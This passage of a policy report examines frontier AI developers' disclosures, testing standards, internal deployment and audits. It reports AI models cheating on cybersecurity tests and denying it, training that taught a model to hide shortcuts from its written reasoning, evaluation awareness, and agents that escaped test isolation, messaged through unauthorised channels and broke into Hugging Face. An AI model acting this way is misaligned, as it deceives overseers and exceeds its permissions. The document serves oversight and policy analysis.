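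*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began the longest-running attempt to measure how much developers disclose. A team led by Stanford University researchers scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses the computing power it used. The average score was 37. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit their own reports, some of which included previously unpublished information, and the average rose to 58 across 14 developers.

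The average score then fell to 40.69 across 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, since the team rewrote the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. The team approached 23 companies, but only seven prepared reports, and the team wrote reports for another six. A low score can therefore mean that a company kept information secret or that it did not help the team find it.

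IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, so a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model. The scores of Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35), Meta (31) and xAI (14) average about 33. This fits the idea that competition at the frontier discourages disclosure, though five companies are too few to establish it, and IBM's business customers may demand more documents. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a company could score well by describing careless tests.

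Safety results are more widely available than the index might suggest. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results, and six compare each version of a model with earlier ones. But it can be hard to tell which model a published result describes, because companies often keep a model's name while changing the system behind it. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of systems over 19 months. A customer or rival may therefore read an accurate report about a system the company no longer runs.

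Some reports have come late or not at all. In spring 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after first making the model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. California's law now forbids such a delay for the models it covers. But a deadline does not guarantee quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found reporting on outside assessments had declined in quality over time. Many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and explain little about their methods.

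### Standards for reporting a test

A reporting standard specifies what readers need to know to judge a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Its three lead authors each started from an earlier checklist and separately noted what recent model reports had left out. They then revised the standard with comments from outside experts. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none otherwise. The criteria cover how the test relates to a real threat, how staff built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, how people perform on the same test, and how the result affected the developer's conclusion.

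For the virology questions, Anthropic's card gives the model's score and the experts' average, so a reader can compare the two. For the long virology tasks, the card gives a benchmark of 0.80 but leaves the description of the test mostly to earlier cards. A reader with only this card cannot tell why 0.80 is the right figure or how close it is to a real danger. STREAM would make such gaps easier to notice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, partly to find which criteria developers might struggle to meet. Some details should stay out of public documents. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, and details of a weapons evaluation could help someone build a weapon.

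STREAM grades how clearly a company describes a test, so a bad test with a full description can earn every point. But a clear description lets others see that the test is bad, and it makes companies easier to compare. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses Google's own thresholds, called critical capability levels, which differ from Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. Unless both companies describe their methods, neither can tell from the other's report whether a lower score reflects a weaker model or less effort in testing. If Alder learns that Birch's low score came from a month of serious attempts to draw out a dangerous ability, it has better reason to believe that Birch is taking care.

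### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes even a well-described result harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models before release. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs in one test. This does not establish that the model behaved differently as a result.

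Anthropic tried to measure how evaluation awareness influences behaviour. An automated investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during tests of its conduct, and another model judged what the investigator found. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no indication of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

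Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluation runs, evaluators will see harm in 0.4 per cent of them. If it suspects a test in 10 per cent of its ordinary work, customers will see harm in 9 per cent of tasks, more than twenty times as often. But if suspicion does not change the model's behaviour, both rates are 10 per cent and the evaluation is accurate. A reader cannot tell from the 96 per cent figure alone which situation applies. A developer can investigate by making some tests more realistic or by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, and can then publish the difference in behaviour.

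The corresponding worry in tests of dangerous capabilities is that a model might deliberately do badly. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of this in Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. AISI is also concerned that models are becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from the institute's tests that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

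Cheating can inflate evaluation scores. AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI says that in one evaluation, where a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. AISI also says it may have missed other attempts at cheating. A developer that fails to notice cheating may publish a score that exaggerates the model's skill and omit the more worrying fact that the model cheated.

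### Penalising what a model admits

A model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before answering, can reveal both cheating and suspicion of a test. It is useful only as long as training does not teach the model to leave these out. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any product, that accidentally taught a model to leave them out. The training process penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, and had access to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

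*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer report. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

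If the 26 per cent rise accurately reflects the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them silent, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, yet someone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a great improvement. A law that made companies publish how often their models openly discuss cheating could reward this kind of training, because a developer under competitive pressure can remove the admissions much more easily than the behaviour. Model reports would be harder to misread if developers also had to disclose whether they had rewarded or penalised written reasoning at any point in training.

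### Test scores and help in a laboratory

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, more than twice the experts' average. Answering questions is only part of a virologist's work, so the score does not show that the model would make an amateur as effective as a virologist. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use mid-2025 AI models or a group that had only the internet. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed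 the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI showed no clear benefit even though models of that period already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks.

The trial is good evidence that a high test score does not translate directly into practical help, but weaker evidence that the help was negligible. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. The result is also weak evidence about Mythos 5.1, which came out more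 than a year after the models Hong and colleagues tested.

A test score can also understate the danger. Anthropic warns that short automated tests may miss improvements in general ability that make biological research more productive. Trials with people measure the danger more directly, but they take months, and companies release models faster than that. Anthropic says it may omit these trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because their results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible for a minor update. But for a new frontier model, a trial is one of the most informative parts of testing, and because it is also one of the slowest, a company that fears a rival's release has a reason to skip it.

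### Incentives to know less

A company has less to explain if it never tests for a dangerous ability, because finding one may oblige it to add safeguards, postpone a release or explain why it did neither. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it means the crimes that never enter official records, and applies it to AI. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of the samples in the training runs behind two cases of misbehaviour that it reported, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. If a company raised its coverage from 20 per cent to 100, it might find five times as many incidents, and anyone who compared only the totals would think its models had become more dangerous.

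Staff may also write less down. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers at other companies might advise researchers not to put their doubts in writing. Such advice would harm safety inside those companies too, because engineers rely on written records to find faults. This effect is plausible but not documented.

Choosing flattering tests is easier to hide. Suppose a model's true ability lies exactly at a danger threshold, so each test has an even chance of scoring it below the threshold. If a developer runs five independent tests, the probability of at least one reassuring result is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. A developer that can choose which test to publish can therefore nearly always publish a reassuring result without reporting a false number.

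Common standards can prevent this if they require every developer to name its tests in advance, make a minimum effort to draw out the ability, and report all the results. They also make testing less of a competitive disadvantage, since rivals have to spend the time as well. Incident totals would be easier to compare if each company had to state what share of its training and internal use it monitored. STREAM covers only the reporting part of such a scheme. New York's new AI office could use its rule-making power to require some of the rest.

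A fixed list of tests would soon become outdated. Anthropic intends to drop its DNA screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. New tests can also reveal abilities that an older report could not have covered. Cheng points out that nobody knew at Gemini 3.1 Pro's release that it had an unusual ability to control its written reasoning, because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. Developers therefore need some freedom to change their tests, but a standard could require them to explain why they dropped a test and to publish results from the old and new versions side by side for at least one model.

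No reporting format can establish that a company made the effort it describes. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, and the company could have vetoed the review's publication. The reviewers could judge whether the report's argument made sense, but they would have needed access to Anthropic's records to find out which tests it had run and left out.

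## Disclosing deployment decisions, including use inside the company

Developers publish model reports when they release a model, so a company can use a model internally for as long as it likes without publishing one. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mostly from such a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal-only research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

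### How the public learned of the attack

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when AI agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The facts came out over almost six weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, including one it had not released |
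| 28 July | OpenAI | It had never planned to release that model, and its agents had also used accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A full technical report, with warning signs from before the attack |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | An independent report on the agents' misbehaviour |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, began containing it and told the public before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and promptly announced it the next day, but the details took longer. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, while executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more information. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement, as Fortune noted.

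The August report disclosed what a regulator would most have wanted to know in June. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but the public did not learn of this for three months. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant the messages were.

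Outsiders might never have learned of the incident if the agents had attacked only OpenAI. In mid-July the agents also took control of one of the company's research clusters, which no other organisation had any reason to report. METR president Chris Painter told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In this case, officials got much of that information because there was a victim outside the company.

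Secrecy about internal models affects the race more when those models do research. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, begin the year level, and Alder's new internal model doubles the speed of its research. If Alder releases nothing for six months, by July it has done work that would once have taken a year, while Birch has done half as much and has seen no product that would reveal the gap. Birch also cannot tell whether Alder has tested the model properly. By the time Alder publishes a report on the model, the model may already have helped build its successor.

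### Gaps in four sets of rules

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared how far internal use is covered by the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They argue that internal models can need closer oversight than products because staff often use versions that comply with any request, and may let those versions read or change the company's code or start training runs.

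All four sets of rules leave some doubt about whether they cover internal use. The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it covers general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act closes most of this gap by treating a model as on the market once it is part of a system in service. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act covers most internal models that have access to tools and company data. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that speeding up commercial product development should not qualify.

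In California and New York, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. Both states also require a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear whether ten researchers using a model all day would count, or a thousand using it once a week. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. It would ban developers that don't comply from deploying a model, but only outside the company, so a developer that never released its best model could ignore the request without triggering the ban.

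Rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Engineers can retrain an internal model every day or connect it to new tools, because it has no customers who need it to stay stable. California and New York let each developer set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. If daily changes each improved an internal system by 1 per cent on some measure of ability, no single change would seem to matter, but the system would score almost two and a half times as high after the 90 days between quarterly summaries. The European Code requires an update when a provider has reason to think that changes, such as new tools or extra inference computing, have materially undermined its case for safety, but it leaves that judgment to the provider.

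The most serious gap is that officials cannot independently find out which internal models exist. Customers, journalists and researchers notice the faults of a released product, but nobody outside a company sees its internal models. New York's register will list the developers that operate there, but not the models they use. The federal bill would give officials strong powers to demand material, but they would have to know whom to ask. In Europe, providers owe detailed model reports when they place a model on the market, so for a purely internal model officials mainly receive the company's general safety framework. If the broad reading of the Act is correct, providers would owe those reports for many internal models too, but that reading is untested.

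California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and OpenAI was required to submit at least one covering the months before the attack. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI mentioned what its staff had seen in May. Even if it did, officials could not check the summary because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they do not receive the underlying test data.

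Kwon and Casper set out possible remedies without choosing between them. Duties could begin when a model does work that the company relies on, or gains access to sensitive systems. This matches the danger well but depends on the company describing its own practices honestly. Duties could instead begin when the total computing used for a model's inference passes a set limit. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that handles a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly. They also suggest a regulator could bar a company from releasing products until its internal use complied. For a company in a close race, this would probably be a much stronger threat than California's fine of up to $1 million.

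### What a company could report

To make the duty specific, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen questions about a company's internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Kwon and Casper limit the term "internal deployment" to models available only inside the company, but Charnock and colleagues include any model whose work shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition is better for addressing race dynamics, because a public model may speed up research a great deal once staff give it access to their code and computing clusters.

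A company would report how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, and how the internal models score on a few tests of research and software engineering. It would also report what share of its internal inference computing goes to models doing this kind of work. Officials could take a rise in that share as a warning that the company is automating its research. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that rivals who saw the rise might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. They suggest giving such figures to regulators, or to outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. The test scores may become less useful, because the best models may soon be close to the maximum on both tests that Charnock and colleagues name.

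The questions about usage cover the tasks that models perform, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The pipeline is the software and data that produce the next model, so a mistake or act of sabotage there could affect every later model. The share of changes reviewed indicates how well the company is protected against this. But a company could raise that share from 50 to 95 per cent by having experts glance at each change for a few seconds, so the answer must also describe the method of review. A detailed answer might show competitors a new way of using models, and a low share might attract unwelcome attention from regulators.

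For safety mitigations, a company would explain how it monitors its internal models and how hard it has tried to defeat its own safeguards. Describing the safeguards on public products is not enough. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had turned off some of them for the evaluation to measure the models' full ability. Outside testing can also improve a company's defences. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing such weaknesses would help attackers, and possibly a misbehaving model. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish how they train models to behave well but share the details of monitors only with trusted outsiders.

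Governance covers who may use a model, what they may not use it for, and what staff will do if it behaves badly. Anthropic, for example, set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before deploying the model widely inside the company. If OpenAI had published a plan for responding to alerts, outsiders could later have asked whether the staff on duty on 27 June had followed it. But publication could also lower standards, because a company might point to a rival's weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough.

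Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to answer everything begin with four questions: which bad behaviours they monitor and how they will respond, how internal models' abilities differ from public ones, what safeguards they have, and how much of the training pipeline humans review. They chose these for their high benefit and low burden. The questions also suit companies in a race, because three concern a company's conduct, where answers could reassure a rival, and none covers how much computing power goes to internal research. However, a company with much stronger internal models would reveal its lead if it publicly answered the question about abilities.

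*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, sets out a single standard for internal-use reports that would meet the requirements of the EU, California and New York. Charnock and colleagues describe a related proposal to make a report's length depend on how much the risk has changed. A company could confirm its earlier assessment in a quarter with little change and write a full new one after a large increase in a model's abilities.

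### Measuring the automation of research

The figure most relevant to the race is how much AI speeds up a company's research. Companies cannot measure this directly, so they publish figures that are easier to collect.

The most familiar measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its main software, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. This share can rise almost to 100 per cent without a similar rise in the speed of research, because people still have to decide what to build and check the result. The Decoder reported that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

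The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested Claude's judgement by having it choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is more informative than a count of lines of code because choosing what to do next is a large part of research, but a result at selected difficult points may not hold for a whole project.

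A company could also estimate what share of its research is led by AI, with people only supervising. If it used its own models to rate the work, it could classify far more than people could read, but the ratings might reflect the models' blind spots. If the rater also became more likely over time to label the same kind of work as AI-led, the estimates would overstate the growth in AI's share.

If AI leads a large share of a company's research, that does not imply an equally large increase in speed. Suppose AI leads a quarter of the research, work that used to take a quarter of the total time. Even if AI now did that work instantly, the other three-quarters would take as long as before, so research would be only 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. The speedup would be greater if AI also helped with the work that people led.

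The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, helps to reconcile two of Anthropic's statements. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's report that staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but in August the company said it did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its research. Suppose half of a project's time goes to tasks that AI makes four times as fast, and half to review and waiting for experiments, which AI does not speed up. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625, of its old time, so it moves only 1.6 times as fast. A rival who saw only the fourfold figure would greatly overestimate Anthropic's advantage.

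Outsiders can test public models themselves, but this too is becoming harder. METR estimates the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. The Next Web reported that this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the newer rate it grows eightfold in a year, up from a little more than threefold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

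Even assessors with full access can struggle to interpret the evidence. When METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic in October, it found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. The two disagree, however, about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR considers plausible. If a law required companies to report crossing such a threshold, two honest experts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether a company had crossed it.

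### Quarterly reports to the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation, would require developers to report regularly on the automation of their research, and it treats internal use of a model as deployment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the plan after AI incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It would cover any company that has both started a training run of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the revenue test in California and New York, these thresholds would include a well-funded start-up with no product to sell.

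The model for these reports is American securities law, under which listed companies publish accounts every quarter and announce important events in between. An AI developer would file a confidential report with the government every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research.

Each quarterly filing would state the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four broad categories of research. The group prefers this measure to estimates of how many researchers' hours the AI has saved, because examiners can check the share against computing records. Companies could add their own estimates of hours saved. One weakness of the measure is that the share would fall if a more efficient model did the same research with half the computing power, even though humans were doing no more of the work.

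Companies would also report in their filings whether people still had meaningful control and what share of the AI's output humans had examined. Under the plan's test for control, supervisors must be able to intervene before the AI's work enters the company's wider research, and must have enough information and time to check it. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a day and twenty reviewers can each properly examine 50 of them, so the team covers 10 per cent. If the agents' output doubles each quarter and the team stays the same size, coverage falls to 5 per cent and then to 2.5, and officials could follow the decline from one filing to the next.

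The government would publish combined figures for the industry and require public summaries only in the safety, evaluation and oversight category. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure in itself. The plan thus removes part of the incentive to stay silent that California's lawsuit against OpenAI may have created, though companies could still be sued under state law.

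Like other confidential filings, these would neither provoke rivals nor reassure them. The plan instead relies on officials to notice when automation is advancing faster than the rules can handle, and to tighten the rules for everyone. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes making more of this information public, including each company's progress towards automating its research. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also recommends that companies publish what they know about trends in automation. This would give outside scientists far more information, but a named company's progress would provoke competitors more than any other figure on the list.

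### When the duty to report should begin

Legislators also have to decide what event requires a report. Releases are convenient because companies already test their models and write system cards then. But companies are also in the greatest hurry at release. If a company cannot sell a product until a report is ready, managers will press staff to finish the report even if it is poor, because a late release loses customers and a poor report has few consequences. Safety researchers may then spend time on paperwork that they could have spent examining the model.

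A rule tied to releases may also lead people to think a model is safe until customers can use it, when much of the danger may come earlier. If the requirements are heavy, a company has one more reason to keep its best model in-house, where neither customers nor rivals can see what it does.

Requiring the report before internal deployment would, in principle, ensure that risks are assessed before they arise. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally sceptical of new AI rules but finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors than to ban self-improving AI. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. Others worry that tying reports to internal deployment would make the rush worse. A company that releases four models a year might deploy a new version internally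 every week, which would mean 52 reports instead of four. Each day of waiting would also slow the research the model was meant to speed up. Companies would strongly resist disclosing models their competitors did not know existed.

It can also be hard to tell when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may move gradually from an experiment to something staff depend on, without anybody deciding to deploy it. A company that wanted to delay its report could keep calling the model an experiment.

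The alternative is to report at fixed intervals on everything the company does with AI internally. Staff can plan for the deadline, and no product has to wait for the report, which also covers research that never leads to a release. Charnock and colleagues favour a separate report of this kind, at least every 90 days and sooner if internal use changes significantly. They admit that such changes may be frequent and that the extra reports could bring back the rush.

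If reports are due at a fixed interval of 90 days, a company that starts using a model the day after one report need not disclose it until the next. Until then, outsiders have to treat evidence about older models as evidence about the new one. This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards have enough margin to be adequate for the models it expects to have in six months. If AI made research four times as fast, 90 days would bring a year's progress at the old rate, and the company would have to report about every three weeks to keep the same margin. A law could shorten the interval as automation increased, based on measures in the company's own filings.

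A company might also have to describe in its periodic reports any secret model that is far more capable than its public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. Delaying publication by a few months would protect the company's release plans, as long as AI progress continues at roughly its present speed.

A report for the second quarter of 2026 could have alerted officials to OpenAI's problem before the attack, but only if the company had finished it within a few days of the end of June. The report would also have had to mention the messages that a team saw in May, but OpenAI's managers had not yet understood their importance. A duty to report any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one, would have been more likely to alert officials, because staff would not have had to judge how serious the escape was.

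### One assessment of four companies

In early 2026, METR piloted a periodic assessment that was not tied to model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks ending 16 March.

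METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies could decide which of their private facts appeared in METR's report, but they had no right to approve the report. METR acknowledges that it made concessions to secure their cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn during the exercise without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. Because a company with something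 serious to hide could have left quietly, the participation of all four is less reassuring than it would be under a compulsory scheme.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This makes the report a poor guide for a customer choosing between them, but it also gives rivals less reason to chase whichever company is ahead. Birch could learn from such a report that the whole industry had trouble controlling its agents, without learning that Alder was six months ahead. Birch also wouldn't learn whether Alder was more careful than the others, so the report would be more useful for supporting a common safety standard than for reassuring one rival about another.

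METR published its findings in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents then did much of what METR had warned about, communicating through channels their developers had not authorised and acting outside their assigned tasks. METR could not have examined the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI began the training runs that produced it in May and June, after the assessment period ended.

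## Checking whether disclosures are true and complete

METR could assess four companies only because all four gave it access. Most disclosures get less outside scrutiny, since a company describes its own conduct and readers decide whether to believe it.

Suppose Alder thinks it equally likely that its rival Birch takes care or cuts corners. Birch then publishes a statement that it tested its new model thoroughly. A careless Birch would publish the same statement, so Alder has learned nothing. Its estimate *p* stays at one-half, below the two-thirds at which Alder would take care too. Now suppose an inspector examines Birch. The inspector always passes a careful company, and wrongly passes a careless one with probability *f*. If Birch passes, the probability that it is careful becomes

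0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1 / (1 + *f*),

which is above two-thirds whenever *f* is below one-half. Even an inspector who misses four careless companies in ten could therefore change what Alder does. If Alder had begun with a more suspicious estimate of 0.3, the inspector could miss only about two in ten. The difficulty is that Alder has to know roughly what *f* is, and inspectors of AI companies do not yet have the track record to show it.

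A report can also be accurate but leave out the most important facts. An inspector needs the model and the test to check a published score, but needs the company's records or information from an employee to find out whether the company ran other tests and did not disclose them.

### Tests by the government

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the company's disclosures about it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, does this testing under voluntary agreements with companies. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the department said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S.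 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after their public release.

Such tests can expose a developer that understated a model's abilities or made little effort to draw them out. They reveal much less about how the developer trained the model, what went wrong during training, or how its staff use the model. Tests tied to public release would also have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

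CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One year's budget would come to about $330,000 for each of the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI expected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in.

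By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills in Congress and most people in the field still use the name CAISI.

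Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened a finding, and a clean result for Birch can't reassure Alder if Alder never hears of it.

Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish by writing it into law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise funding for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, a president could choose a compliant director.

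OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a CAISI evaluation before release should be compulsory. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that CAISI could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If the deadline were eight weeks and a thorough evaluation took ten, the developer could release the model with the evaluation incomplete. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on CAISI's staffing. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre, which counts in its favour, but a company in a hurry would still benefit if Congress did not provide the money.

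Khan also questions how soon government testers could use their main advantage, which is access to classified intelligence and the state's weapons experts. The clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to involve them in testing AI models do not yet exist in usable form.

### Auditors, and who pays them

An auditor examines the company as well as the model, and with access to internal documents, logs and staff can compare what a developer said with what it did. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had only OpenAI's public documents. An auditor could have checked which safeguards were in place on the day of release.

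How much an auditor catches depends on who chooses the evidence. Suppose one in every thousand records of an AI agent's work inside a company shows serious misconduct. An auditor who reads 1,000 random records has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad case, and a 95 per cent chance with 3,000. If the company picks the records, the auditor could read 3,000 and see no misconduct. The 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much they can establish. Its lowest level is a time-limited examination of particular systems, and its highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

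An audit can be too narrow even when the auditor has good access. OpenAI's proposal includes a yearly independent audit, but Khan points out that the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, and would not have to check whether the public report was complete or the redactions were justified. She suggests that companies also file an unredacted version with a regulator, who could compare the two. This would seem to add little work, because a company must already have the full version to redact it.

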